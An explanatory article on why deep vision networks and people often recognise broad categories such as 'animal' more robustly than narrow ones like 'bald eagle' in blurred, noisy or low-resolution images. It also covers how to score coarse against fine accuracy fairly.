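# Coarse and fine classification of degraded images by deep vision networks

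## What are coarse and fine recognition, and what is a degraded image?

Deep vision networks are computer programs that learn from labelled pictures how to classify new ones. Coarse recognition means assigning a picture to a broad class, such as animal or vehicle. Fine recognition means assigning it to a narrower class within the broad one, such as a species, a dog breed or a car model. When a picture is degraded, for example because it is blurred, noisy or very small, a network may still identify the broad class correctly even if it gets the narrow class wrong.

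Shrinking a photograph of a bald eagle to 16 by 16 pixels leaves 256 coloured squares that show a dark mass, a pale patch where the white head was, and some sky. "Animal", "bird" and "bald eagle" are all correct labels for the image, but they need different amounts of evidence. Recognising an animal only requires ruling out cars, chairs and the like, while recognising a bald eagle requires ruling out the golden eagle, the vulture and every other large dark bird, mostly from details of beak and plumage that so few pixels cannot show.

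Real networks make this kind of mistake. Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025), in *LR0.FM*, a benchmark of low-resolution images, give the example of the model EVA-CLIP, which confuses a bald eagle with a vulture at low resolution. The species is wrong, but the broader classes, bird and animal, are right. Over 15 datasets, one version of the model averaged 69.6% accuracy at full size, 53.5% at 32 by 32 pixels and 28.1% at 16 by 16. These figures count only exact labels, so they don't show how many errors stayed within the right broad class. Pathak and colleagues describe the errors as semantically reasonable, but one of their examples is a confusion between a church and a volcano, which may have similar outlines but hardly belong to the same category.

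### From pixels to class probabilities

An image enters a network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. These pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers coming in by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sums, for instance replacing negative ones with zero. Each result is the activity of one unit. Units in the first layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to textures and parts, and the last ones to combinations that go with whole objects. The final layer has one score *z* for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

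p(class i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights over millions of labelled images to raise the probability of the correct label. Nobody specifies which features the units should respond to, so they can come to respond to anything in the images that helps predict the label.

A convolutional network slides small filters over the whole image, so a filter that detects edges can do so anywhere in it. Each unit in an early layer responds to only a small area of the image, and units in later layers respond to larger areas. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A mechanism called attention then combines information from all the patches, starting in the first layer.

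Software has to enlarge the 16-by-16 eagle to 224 by 224 before the network can process it, so one patch covers little more than a single pixel of the shrunken photograph. Transformers still did better than convolutional networks on pictures this small. Pathak and colleagues compared versions of CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, and found that one transformer version kept on average 21% of its full-size accuracy at 16 by 16. The smallest convolutional version kept 10%, and a convolutional version with four times as many parameters as the transformer kept 12%.

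CLIP and EVA-CLIP are vision-language models that pair an image network, which can be of either type, with a network that processes text. Training on captioned pictures (400 million for CLIP) pushes the two networks to produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and its caption. To classify a photograph, a researcher writes a phrase for each candidate label, such as "a photo of a bald eagle", and picks the label whose phrase produces the list closest to the image's. Other vision-language models generate their answer word by word. With both kinds, the researcher can offer "animal" and "bald eagle" as answers to the same picture, whereas an ordinary classifier can choose only from the labels in its training set.

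### Animal, bird, bald eagle

The standard names for the levels come from psychology. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, distinguished a superordinate level (furniture), a basic level (chair) and a subordinate level (kitchen chair). The basic level is the most inclusive one at which the members of a category still have a lot in common. To find it, they asked 200 students to list the attributes of objects, and counted an attribute if at least six of the 20 students given a name listed it. Furniture had three attributes. Chair, table and lamp averaged nine, and their subordinates, such as kitchen chair and floor lamp, averaged 10.3, so the more specific names added few attributes.

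Rosch and colleagues had treated bird as a superordinate category, eagle as basic and bald eagle as subordinate. But "bird" collected 11 attributes, more than the average for chair, table and lamp, so it behaved like a basic category. Based on that result, animal is the superordinate answer for the tiny photograph, bird is the basic answer and bald eagle is a subordinate answer. The preferred level also shifts with experience. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts categorised things in their own field as fast at the subordinate level as at the basic level.

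"Coarse" and "fine" are looser terms than these because they depend on the alternative. "Dog" is fine compared with "animal" but coarse compared with "beagle". The basic level matters for blurred images because Rosch and colleagues also found that it is the broadest level at which members of a category have similar shapes. Birds have a typical outline, but no typical outline covers snakes, giraffes and eagles. A network that classifies a blurred eagle as an animal is therefore unlikely to be matching it to a general animal shape. Either enough of the bird's shape remains to identify it as a bird, and therefore an animal, or the network is using something else that animal photographs have in common and that survives the blur.

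Much of this research uses networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs organised by WordNet. WordNet is a database that links the meanings of English words by the relation "is a kind of". A bald eagle is a kind of eagle and an eagle is a kind of bird of prey, according to the WordNet links in ConceptNet's *en eagle (n, animal)*; bird and animal come higher up. The version of ImageNet that most researchers use has 1,000 labels and about 1.28 million training images. The organisers chose the labels so that none is an ancestor of another (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Bald eagle is a label, so eagle, bird and animal cannot be.

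An ImageNet classifier thus has no output for "bird", so researchers have to construct the coarse answer from the fine ones. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) did this for 16 everyday categories, including dog, bird, car and chair. They added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet labels under each category and chose the category with the largest sum. A network can then answer "dog" even when its probability is spread over dozens of breeds. Other rules can give different results.

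The labels are also unevenly spread. In 2012 the organisers of the ImageNet challenge replaced 90 labels with dog breeds, which brought the number of breeds to 120, almost one label in eight. *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition* (2015) regroups the labels into 308 basic-level categories, using online workers' judgements of the level of each node in the tree. The smallest category, hatchet, has 891 images, while the dog category has 147,873. Exact-label scoring treats confusing two kinds of terrier as equally wrong as confusing a terrier with a hatchet.

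WordNet arranges word meanings without regard to what things look like. Groups taken directly from it can put "bread" and "mammal" at the same level, although two loaves differ in a different way from a whale and a mouse. For this reason, *BREEDS* (2020), a method for building tests from ImageNet's hierarchy, uses a hand-corrected version of the tree and leaves out some classes. A coarse accuracy figure always depends partly on choices like these.

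### What each degradation removes

A degradation is a controlled loss of image information. Degradations are easiest to compare by spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across a given stretch of the image. Low frequencies carry the broad areas of light and dark, while high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. The Fourier transform breaks any image down into waves of different frequencies. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests).

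Blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, usually with weights that follow a bell curve. A wider curve gives a stronger blur. Blurring removes high frequencies and keeps low ones, so in a photo of an eagle, the feathers and the hook of the beak disappear, but the bird's general shape, colour and position remain. Geirhos and colleagues used standard deviations from 1 to 40 pixels on images 256 pixels wide.

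Low resolution has a similar effect, but with a hard limit. A row of 16 pixels can represent at most eight cycles, and a 16-by-16 image has only 256 pixels, about 0.5% of the 50,176 in a standard input. The method of enlarging the image also matters, because repeating pixels creates small squares whose sharp borders add high frequencies that were not in the scene.

Noise adds a random number to every pixel. The original pattern is still present, except where the computer clips values at pure black or white. The common "white" noise is equally strong at all frequencies, whereas photographs are strong at low frequencies and weak at high ones, so the noise obscures fine detail first, as blur does. But noise also adds new high-frequency texture, and units that respond to texture will respond to it. In the 2018 experiments, one convolutional network, ResNet-152, labelled almost every very noisy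 image "bottle", whatever it showed.

Phase scrambling does nearly the opposite of blur. It leaves the amplitudes alone and shifts the phase of each wave by a random angle, up to a chosen maximum. The picture keeps roughly the same amount of energy at every scale, including fine detail, but the waves no longer line up into edges and outlines. At the full 180 degrees, the picture of the eagle looks something like cloudy wallpaper. ResNet-152 responded to phase noise mostly with "dog" or "bird". This can make scores at the level of animals misleading, since a network that always answered "dog" would be marked correct on every eagle, cat and elephant.

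Researchers often use a ready-made set of degradations. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, applied 15 types of corruption to ImageNet, each at five strengths. Several imitate common faults: Gaussian noise imitates the effect of poor light, motion blur that of a moving camera, and pixelation that of enlarging a small picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that results on 32-by-32 images did not predict how well networks would handle the same corruptions on larger images.

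### Three explanations for the same behaviour

If a network labels the tiny eagle as a vulture or a kite but never as a truck, at least three explanations are possible, and they can all be true at once.

The simplest explanation is that the degraded image holds more information about the broad category than about the narrow one. For example, a network might measure a single quantity on which two species sit one unit apart, while animals and vehicles sit four units apart. If the measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, a rule that splits each pair at its midpoint separates the species 99% of the time and the broad classes practically always. If the standard deviation rises to 1, accuracy falls to 69% for the species but only to 98% for the broad classes, because they are further apart on the same scale.

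Ashtiani, Kheradpisheh and colleagues (2017), in *Object categorization in finer levels requires higher spatial frequencies*, provide some evidence for this explanation. They filtered photographs into frequency bands and ran them through two fairly simple computer models, neither of which had a special route for broad categories. With low frequencies alone, both models could separate animals from non-animals, but not birds from cats and dogs, or ducks from pigeons. However, the coarse task was easier than separating animals from objects in general, because the non-animal was always a car and every object appeared in side view.

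Another possibility is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when the accidental link between the two is broken. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of networks that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach. They also built a toy case in which the training pictures always had stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The trained network did well on new pictures of the same kind but fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Similarly, if sky goes with birds in the training photographs, a network may correctly label a blurred eagle "bird" from the large pale sky behind it, even with very little of the bird left. The sky is also information that survives the blur, but it is about the setting and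 becomes misleading when the eagle is in a garage.

The network may instead contain a separate pathway for broad categories, meaning a set of units and connections whose removal harms coarse recognition much more than fine recognition. This idea comes from research on people. Ashtiani and colleagues recount a proposal that a fast route in the brain carries low frequencies to frontal areas, which form a rough guess and send it back to guide the slower analysis of detail. Standard image classifiers pass activity in one direction only, so they cannot contain that loop, but they could still have units that specialise in broad categories. To test for such units, researchers have to look inside the network and switch parts of it off.

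Accuracy scores alone cannot settle which explanation is right, since all three predict that coarse classification withstands more degradation than fine classification. In their 2020 paper on shortcuts, Geirhos and colleagues warn against assuming that human-like performance comes from a human-like strategy. They describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and their apparent ability to distinguish the colours disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

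The same mistake is easy to make with a network that still finds the animal in a blurred photograph. If the cause is a separate pathway, an engineer might monitor it, or repair it without affecting species recognition. If the cause is the distance between categories, there is no separate part to monitor or repair. If the cause is a shortcut, the coarse answer is less reliable than its score suggests and will fail where the background changes.

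## Why did research on people suggest a separate route to the broad category?

The idea that broad categories have their own pathway comes from experiments on human vision. It went against an older view that people first recognise objects at the basic level, such as "dog". In the 1970s, Rosch and colleagues found that people naming pictures freely tended to say "dog" rather than "animal" or "golden retriever". People were also quicker to confirm that a picture showed a dog than that it showed an animal. Psychologists call this the basic-level advantage, and many inferred that the brain recognises the dog first and only then works out that it is an animal.

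Blurred photographs are hard to reconcile with that view. If people could recognize an animal only after recognizing it as a dog or a bird, they could not see an animal in a picture too poor to show which kind it was. Research on infants also raised doubts. *The Time-Course of Ultrarapid Categorization* (Vanmarcke, Calders and Wagemans, 2016) describes experiments in which infants of 9 to 14 months seemed to grasp broad classes such as animals and vehicles before they could name anything.

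The older experiments also relied on words. Participants named a picture or compared it with a name, and their answers usually took 600 ms or more. "Dog" is the usual word for a dog, so it may come to mind sooner than "animal" even if the person has already seen that it is an animal.

### Spotting the animal before the bird

Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009), in *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, used a task that required no naming. Participants held down a button, saw a photograph for 26 ms, and let go as fast as they could if it contained the target. The target was any animal in some blocks, and only birds or only dogs in others. Nobody saw the same photograph twice, but each bird photograph served as an "animal" for some participants and as a "bird" for others, so differences between photographs could not explain any difference in performance between the animal and bird blocks.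 In the bird and dog blocks, half of the non-target photographs showed other animals.

People took 40 ms longer on average to respond to a bird than to an animal (434 against 394 ms), and about 65 ms longer to respond to a dog than to an animal (452 against 386 ms). The delay was similar for quick and slow responses. Accuracy was high throughout, and people correctly ignored at least 99% of the pictures without animals. Other animals caused 90% of the false alarms in the bird task and 95% in the dog task. A person who lets go of the button for a bear when looking for a dog makes the same kind of error as a network that labels an eagle a vulture.

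In a second experiment, Macé and colleagues changed only the pictures that participants had to ignore. Fourteen new participants looked for dogs, and took an average of 391 ms when none of the other pictures showed animals, 459 ms when half did, and 478 ms when all did. The same participants took 395 ms to detect any animal. So they detected dogs about as quickly as animals in general when no other animals appeared, because any sign of an animal was then enough to identify a dog.

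Sensitivity, written d′, shows the same thing for accuracy. It combines the hit rate (how often people respond to a target) with the false-alarm rate (how often they respond to something else):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who guesses or responds to everything scores zero, because the two rates are then equal. For the average rates in the second experiment, the formula gives about 3.3 for "animal", 3.6 for "dog" when none of the non-dogs were animals, and 2.6 for "dog" when all of them were. The basic-level task went from slightly easier than the superordinate task to clearly harder, even though its category level stayed the same.

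Macé and colleagues still concluded that a rough representation of "animal" becomes available before the details that identify a bird. They considered whether the brain must finish the broad classification before starting the narrow one, or works on both at once and reaches the broad one sooner. They favoured a theory called parallel distributed processing, in which activity spreads through a single network of simple units and becomes more specific over time. On that theory, "animal" comes first because all animals share some features, such as eyes, a mouth and legs, and no separate route is necessary.

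Later experiments mostly confirmed the advantage but also showed its limits. In *Ultra Rapid Object Categorization*, Praß, Grimsen and colleagues (2013) showed people objects for 30 ms and asked them to choose between two categories. Averaged over conditions, accuracy was about 94% for animal against vehicle, 92% at the basic level and 85% at the subordinate level (German shepherd against St Bernard, for example). Within the basic level, however, people scored about 89% on dog against cat and 94% on car against bus, as high as for animal against vehicle.

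Vanmarcke and colleagues showed 136 people pictures for 16 to 80 ms, each followed by a mask, a scrambled pattern that interrupts further processing. People identified broad categories more accurately than narrower ones. The researchers also cite earlier work in which this advantage disappeared when the target category changed every few trials. If a pathway always delivered the broad category first, the order of the trials should not matter, so part of the advantage seems to come from knowing in advance what to look for.

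In *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination*, Poncet, Batziou and Chakravarthi (2025) repeated the comparison while recording electrical activity from the scalp (EEG). Twenty people saw birds, other animals and vehicles for 150 ms each. They had higher d′ scores and responded faster when deciding "animal or not" than when deciding "bird or not". But they rejected vehicles more accurately in the bird task. This makes sense if distance between categories matters, because a truck resembles a bird even less than it resembles animals in general.

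The EEG results also depended on the task. Poncet and colleagues trained classifiers to identify, from the recordings at each moment, which kind of picture a person was looking at. During the animal task, the classifiers could barely distinguish birds from other animals. During the bird task, they could do so from about 140 ms after the picture appeared, and the difference between the two tasks became reliable at about 245 ms. They could distinguish other animals from vehicles starting at about 120 ms, equally well in both tasks. Poncet and colleagues conclude that the brain processes categories in the same areas whatever the task, and later makes its responses to similar categories more distinct if the task requires it. EEG shows only roughly where activity occurs, so it could miss a small separate route, but these recordings can be explained without one.

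### What low frequencies are enough for

None of these experiments controlled which details of the picture people could use. Ashtiani and colleagues controlled this by filtering photographs into low, intermediate and high spatial frequencies. The published version of their study, *Object Categorization in Finer Levels Relies More on Higher Spatial Frequencies* (2017), reports tests of both people and the two computer models.

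They used 200 greyscale photographs each of ducks, pigeons, cats, dogs and cars. There were three kinds of task:

- **Superordinate:** one of the four animals against cars.
- **Basic:** ducks or pigeons against cats or dogs.
- **Subordinate:** ducks against pigeons.

Each picture appeared for 12.5 ms, followed by a blank screen for 12.5 ms and a noise mask for 150 ms. Participants responded by pressing one of two keys. The low band ended at about 2 cycles per degree of visual angle, and the high band began at about 5. Since the pictures were 11 degrees wide, the low band extended to roughly 22 cycles across the picture, which is considerably more detail than a 16-by-16 image can hold.

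People who saw only low frequencies did well on the superordinate tasks and poorly on the others. Their accuracy on the basic and subordinate tasks rose as the frequencies got higher. Their accuracy on the superordinate tasks fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. With high frequencies alone, accuracy was almost the same at all three levels. The coarse advantage in this experiment therefore appeared largely on low-frequency images. Reaction times increased from the low band to the high band at every level.

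The superordinate scores were so high that they might have hidden differences between the bands, so Ashtiani and colleagues repeated everything with phase noise at strengths of 20, 30, 40 and 50%. Accuracy fell and responses slowed, but the pattern across bands stayed the same. They found no significant interaction between noise and category level, so there was no sign that noise harmed fine recognition more than coarse recognition. Removing high frequencies did harm fine recognition more, so the size of the coarse advantage depends on the kind of degradation, not just its severity.

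The two models did the same tasks. One followed HMAX, an older model of the visual system that detects edges at several scales and orientations, keeps the strongest responses in each neighbourhood, and compares the result with small patches from the training pictures. The other skipped the edge detectors and took its patches directly from the filtered photographs. Both then gave each new picture the label of the most similar training picture. They reproduced the pattern of human accuracy without a special route for broad categories, and Ashtiani and colleagues attributed that pattern mainly to the information in each band.

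This is good evidence that accuracy alone does not require a separate route. It is weaker evidence about speed, because the models had no reaction times. To explain why people were faster at the superordinate tasks, Ashtiani and colleagues relied on earlier evidence that the visual system processes low frequencies sooner. The models were also trained on pictures with the same filtering as the test pictures, so they could learn what a duck looks like when only low frequencies remain. Most deep networks lack this advantage when they classify blurred photographs.

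A bigger difficulty is that cars were the only non-animals, so someone could sort ducks from cars without recognising animals in general. In a similar task by Macé and colleagues, people could detect dogs as fast as they could detect animals when no other animals were present. The categories also became more alike at each step down, from duck and car to duck and dog to duck and pigeon. Because category level and visual similarity changed together, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

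### Reversing the advantage

One way to separate the two is to find pictures in which the broad distinction is hard to see and the narrow one is easy. In *Explaining the Timing of Natural Scene Understanding with a Computational Model*, Sofer, Crouzet and Serre (2015) did this with photographs of scenes. The superordinate task was to tell man-made scenes from natural ones, and the basic task was to tell forests from other natural scenes.

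Sofer and colleagues measured visual difficulty with a simple program. It recorded the strength of edges at four scales and eight orientations in each cell of a 4-by-4 grid, which gave 512 numbers per photograph. A classifier then used these numbers to learn a boundary between two categories, such as natural and man-made. Photographs closer to the boundary should be harder to classify. In practice, they scored each photograph by how often the classifier got it right over many rounds of training and testing, and called this score discriminability.

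The researchers first checked that the score predicted human performance. Eight people saw scenes for 7 ms each and had half a second to answer "natural" or "man-made". Every participant answered more accurately and faster when a photograph's score was higher.

Sofer and colleagues then ran the program on many sets of scene types and picked two. In one set, the superordinate task was easy for the program and the basic task was hard, and in the other the reverse was true. Twelve people did both tasks with each set.

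| Scenes in the set | Man-made or natural (superordinate) | Forest or other natural scene (basic) |
|---|---|---|
| Beaches, cultivated fields and coral reefs; alleys, streets and skyscrapers | d′ 2.31, 356 ms | d′ 1.44, 364 ms |
| Beaches, icebergs and deserts; alleys, amphitheatres and highways | d′ 1.85, 376 ms | d′ 2.28, 357 ms |

With the first set, people did better on the superordinate task and were 8 ms faster at it, but with the second they did better on the basic task and were 19 ms faster at that. Replacing fields and coral reefs with icebergs and deserts presumably made forests easier to pick out, while the new man-made scenes were harder to tell from the natural ones.

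The reversal is hard to reconcile with the idea that the brain must settle the broad category before it can start on the narrow one, because then no choice of pictures could make the narrow judgement faster. A separate, parallel route to the broad category remains possible, but the superordinate advantage is much weaker evidence for it if a simple measure of edges can predict when the advantage reverses.

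The experiment has some limits. It used scenes, and Sofer and colleagues expected that objects would need a more elaborate program. They left out a third task, with mountains, because participants seemed to trade speed against accuracy differently in it. They also had to search for the combination that reversed the advantage. They think broad distinctions are usually easier because of how the world looks, so the advantage should normally return with an ordinary collection of photographs.

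### A fast route through the frontal cortex

Moshe Bar proposed the best-known theory of a fast route for rough information in ordinary object recognition. As Ashtiani and colleagues describe it, magnocellular cells carry the low frequencies to areas such as the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. A rough guess formed there goes back to the inferior temporal cortex, which handles object recognition, and guides the analysis of the finer detail that parvocellular cells deliver more slowly.

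Anatomy gives the theory some support. Pessoa and Adolphs (2010), in *Emotion processing and the amygdala*, describe connections that skip stages of the visual system, including some from visual areas to the frontal cortex. Each stage adds about 10 ms, so skipping stages saves time. In monkeys, the frontal eye fields, which help direct the gaze, can respond to a picture within 40 to 70 ms. That overlaps with the response times of the primary visual cortex, where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex.

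But Bar's route is special because it carries low frequencies, not because it handles broad categories. A rough image may be enough to recognize an animal, and it may also be enough to tell apart two birds with very different outlines. The reaction times recorded by Ashtiani and colleagues fit this reading, since low-frequency images produced the fastest responses at all three levels, including those at which people were often wrong. A fast route for low frequencies could explain why people respond early to some pictures, but the two simple models showed that people's accuracy can be explained without one. Researchers have since built artificial networks that imitate routes of this kind.

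### The "low road" and affective blindsight

A more radical proposal about responses to threats is the "low road" hypothesis, in which a rough image travels from the eyes to the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, without passing through the cortex. It goes instead through the superior colliculus, which helps to control eye movements, and the pulvinar, part of the thalamus. This route is supposedly faster, so an animal could react to something dangerous before identifying it. "Dangerous" is a kind of broad category, because a person can recognize that a snake is a threat and jump away without knowing its species.

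The hypothesis grew out of research on rats, which can learn to fear a sound through a direct connection from the auditory thalamus to the amygdala. The most striking human evidence comes from people who have lost conscious sight in part of the visual field after damage to the primary visual cortex. Some of them can still guess correctly about things shown there, an ability called blindsight, or affective blindsight when the guesses are about emotion. *Relating Blindsight and AI* (Bensemann, Bao et al., 2021) reports that such patients can judge simple emotions from faces they do not consciously see, but not complex ones such as guilt or arrogance. It also cites a finding that low-frequency images work better than high-frequency ones, as measured by activity in the amygdala rather than by the number of correct answers.

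In these patients, coarse recognition appears to survive without fine recognition. Pessoa and Adolphs accept that such patients respond to emotional pictures, but argue that the low road explains this poorly. Their main objection is anatomical. The visual part of the superior colliculus connects to the inferior pulvinar, while the connection to the amygdala starts in the medial pulvinar, and they found no evidence of a visual link between the two parts. The pulvinar also seems to depend on the cortex. Damage to the primary visual cortex abolishes responses in the inferior pulvinar, whereas damage to the colliculus has little effect on pulvinar cells. The comparison with rats is also weak, because sounds go through much more processing before they reach the cortex than images do.

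The proposed route is also not especially fast. In monkeys, pulvinar cells respond after 60 to 80 ms, about the same time as early visual areas of the cortex. The amygdala usually responds after 100 to 200 ms in monkeys, and in people its single cells generally start responding at around 200 ms. The cortex has time for a lot of processing by then. The EEG signals that Poncet and colleagues recorded already differed between animals and vehicles at about 120 ms.

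The amygdala also uses fine detail. Some of its cells in monkeys respond to the faces of particular individuals, which requires such detail, and people rely heavily on high frequencies around the eyes to recognise fear. Pessoa and Adolphs also describe a patient, S.M., without a working amygdala. In one test, a flickering pattern shown to one eye hid a face shown to the other, and the face gradually became stronger until the person noticed it. S.M. noticed fearful faces sooner than happy ones, as healthy people did, so this advantage does not depend on the amygdala.

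Another line of evidence for the low road came from healthy people who saw an emotional picture for about 30 ms, followed by a mask. Researchers assumed that nobody could see the picture, and treated any effect as unconscious. Lähteenmäki, Hyönä and colleagues tested this assumption in *Affective Processing Requires Awareness* (2015). In their first experiment, people saw pictures of snakes, spiders, puppies, kittens, desserts and rotten food for 10, 40 or 80 ms. In one block they judged whether each picture was pleasant, and in another whether it showed an animal or an object. After each picture, about half of the participants also rated how clearly they had seen it.

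| What the person reported | Correct on animal or object | Correct on pleasant or unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Saw nothing | 50% | 51% |
| Glimpsed something | 67% | 63% |
| Could probably tell what it was | 94% | 91% |
| Saw it clearly | 97% | 96% |

Guessing would give 50%, so people who saw nothing could tell neither whether the picture was pleasant nor whether it showed an animal. At 10 ms, accuracy over all trials was 53 to 54%, slightly but reliably above chance, because people glimpsed some of the pictures. Anyone who looked only at exposure time could have mistaken this for unconscious recognition. When people saw the pictures well, they were about 60 ms faster at judging "animal or object" than "pleasant or unpleasant", the opposite of what the low road predicts. Four more experiments, including one with fearful and happy faces, led to the same conclusion about awareness.

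Lähteenmäki and colleagues also varied the categories, and concluded that recognition starts at the basic level and ends with broad emotional judgements. This order is closer to Rosch's than to that of Macé and colleagues, which is another sign that the order depends on the task and the alternatives.

Their participants had healthy brains, so the experiments do not directly explain blindsight. To explain it, Pessoa and Adolphs point to connections that bypass the primary visual cortex, running from the lateral geniculate nucleus, the main relay between the eyes and the cortex, to later visual areas. In monkeys without a primary visual cortex, these connections still activate several other visual areas and allow some detection of objects. A patient could therefore respond to an unseen face by way of the cortex. Pessoa and Adolphs suggest that the healthy brain also uses many such paths at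 once, so that rough and detailed information arrive in overlapping waves.

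## How can coarse and fine accuracy be compared fairly?

Most of the experiments on people used a two-way choice at every level, such as "animal or not" and "bird or not", so guessing helped equally at both. With networks, researchers usually have the network pick one of 100 or 1,000 narrow labels, then look up which broad class that label belongs to. Guessing then helps more at the coarse level, which gives that level an advantage unrelated to vision.

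### The coarse score can never be lower

Suppose each fine class belongs to exactly one coarse class, and a table T records which, so that T(bald eagle) = bird. If the network's answer f is the true class y, then T(f) = T(y), and the coarse answer is correct as well. Every picture that counts as correct at the fine level therefore also counts as correct at the coarse level:

coarse accuracy ≥ fine accuracy

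This is true of any network, any set of pictures and any degradation, even if the table groups unrelated classes such as bald eagles and teapots. So finding that coarse accuracy stays above fine accuracy as blur increases is not a discovery by itself.

The size of the difference is informative, because it depends on where the errors fall. Perotti, Bertolotto and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding*, give the example of a maple that a network labels as an oak, which is wrong at the fine level but right at the level of trees. If a is the fine accuracy and w is the share of fine errors that stay in the right group, then

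coarse accuracy = a + (1 − a) × w

A network that sorts pictures into 100 classes, in 10 groups of 10, might get 20% of blurred pictures exactly right. If its errors fall evenly on the 99 wrong classes, nine of which are in the right group, then w, the share of errors that stay in the right group, is 9/99, or 9.1%. Coarse accuracy is then 20% + 80% × 9.1% = 27.3%, about seven points above fine accuracy, even though the network has no tendency to confuse similar things. If the measured coarse accuracy is 60%, then w = (60 − 20)/80 = 50%, so half of the errors stay in the right group, compared with 9.1% if they fell evenly.

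### Correcting for chance

Guessing gives 1% accuracy with 100 classes and 10% with 10 groups. A common correction rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

In the example, the fine score is (0.20 − 0.01)/0.99 = 0.19 and the coarse score is (0.60 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.56. The coarse-fine gap is the difference between the unrounded scores, 0.36. If the errors had been spread evenly across the wrong fine classes, the coarse score would have been (0.273 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.19, equal to the fine score, so the gap would have been zero.

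This works for any number of classes K in G equal groups. The share of evenly spread errors that land in the right group is

w₀ = (K/G − 1) / (K − 1)

The coarse error rate is (1 − a)(1 − w). Dividing each error rate by the error rate of a guesser and subtracting gives

gap = (1 − a) × G/(G − 1) × (w − w₀)

The gap is therefore positive only if more errors stay in the right group than an even spread would put there.

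Perotti and colleagues report results for an ordinary network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures with 100 classes in 20 groups of five. The network got 22.5% of the fine labels wrong, but only 14.0% of the groups. About 38% of its errors stayed in the right group, compared with 4% if errors were spread evenly over the other classes. The corrected scores are 0.77 for fine labels and 0.85 for groups, a gap of 0.08 on pictures of the kind the network had trained on. When the classes were sorted into eight, four and two groups, the error rate fell to 9.2%, 4.5% and 3.0%, partly because guessing succeeds more often when the groups are larger.

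Unequal groups make matters worse. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, derive the coarse accuracy to expect if researchers assign classes to groups at random:

expected coarse accuracy = a + (1 − a) × Σ Pᵣ²

Pᵣ is the share of test pictures in group r. The formula counts the true class among the possible wrong answers, so it gives 28% for the example above instead of 27.3%. Suppose the 100 classes form one group of 91 and nine groups of one. There are still 10 groups, but the same network, with the same 20% fine accuracy, now has an expected coarse accuracy of about 86%. Dividing 1 by the number of groups would badly underestimate chance accuracy here. Researchers can avoid the problem by using groups of equal size, or by calculating accuracy separately for each group and averaging.

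### Random groupings as a control

The formulas assume that errors are spread evenly, but real networks give some wrong answers more often than others. A more direct check is to shuffle the classes among the groups, keeping the group sizes the same, and score the same answers again. Any of coarse accuracy's advantage that remains after the shuffle comes from the number and size of the groups.

Malashin and colleagues compared real groups with random ones, mainly to study how fast networks learn coarse and fine labels. They sorted ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 522 artifacts, 398 animals and 80 others, then made three random groups of the same sizes. On ordinary photographs, ResNet-50 identified the exact label for 79.0% of images, the real group for 97.7% and the random group for 87.6%. Merging labels into three large groups therefore accounted for 8.6 of the 18.7 points between coarse and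 fine accuracy, or almost half. For the smaller ResNet-18, the figures were 69.8%, 96.3% and 83%, and the share was about half.

The control takes little computation because researchers can reuse the network's saved predictions. Repeating the shuffle 1,000 times at each level of blur or noise would show how much the random scores vary, which matters when there are few classes.

Comparing real groups with random ones has a limitation. Animals resemble one another more than they resemble a random mixture of dogs, kettles and bridges, so a network should classify real groups more accurately than random ones whether or not it has a special route for animals. A stricter control would group classes by a simple measure of colour and outline, ignoring what they are. If accuracy held up under blur as well for these groups as for the real ones, there would be no reason to think that the category itself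 mattered.

### Three readouts, three results

So far the coarse answer has come from the network's top fine answer. This readout ignores everything except the most probable fine label. Malashin and colleagues used it, as did Garg, Sani and Anand (2022) in *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity*.

Geirhos and colleagues (2018) instead summed the probabilities in each group. Summing can break the rule that coarse accuracy is never lower than fine accuracy. Suppose a network's classes are 120 dog breeds and 20 kinds of bird. For a blurred photograph of a bald eagle, it assigns 0.30 to bald eagle, 0.10 to the other 19 birds combined, and 0.005 to each dog breed. The top fine label is correct, but the coarse label is wrong, because the dog breeds sum to 0.60 and the birds to 0.40.

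| Readout | Dog | Bird | Coarse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of the top label | top breed 0.005 | bald eagle 0.30 | bird |
| Sum within the group | 0.60 | 0.40 | dog |
| Average within the group | 0.005 | 0.02 | bird |

If the picture shows a bald eagle, the fine answer is right, but summing gives the wrong coarse answer. If it shows a beagle, summing is the only readout that gets the coarse answer right. We can learn little about the network's vision from either result, because the probabilities are the same in every row.

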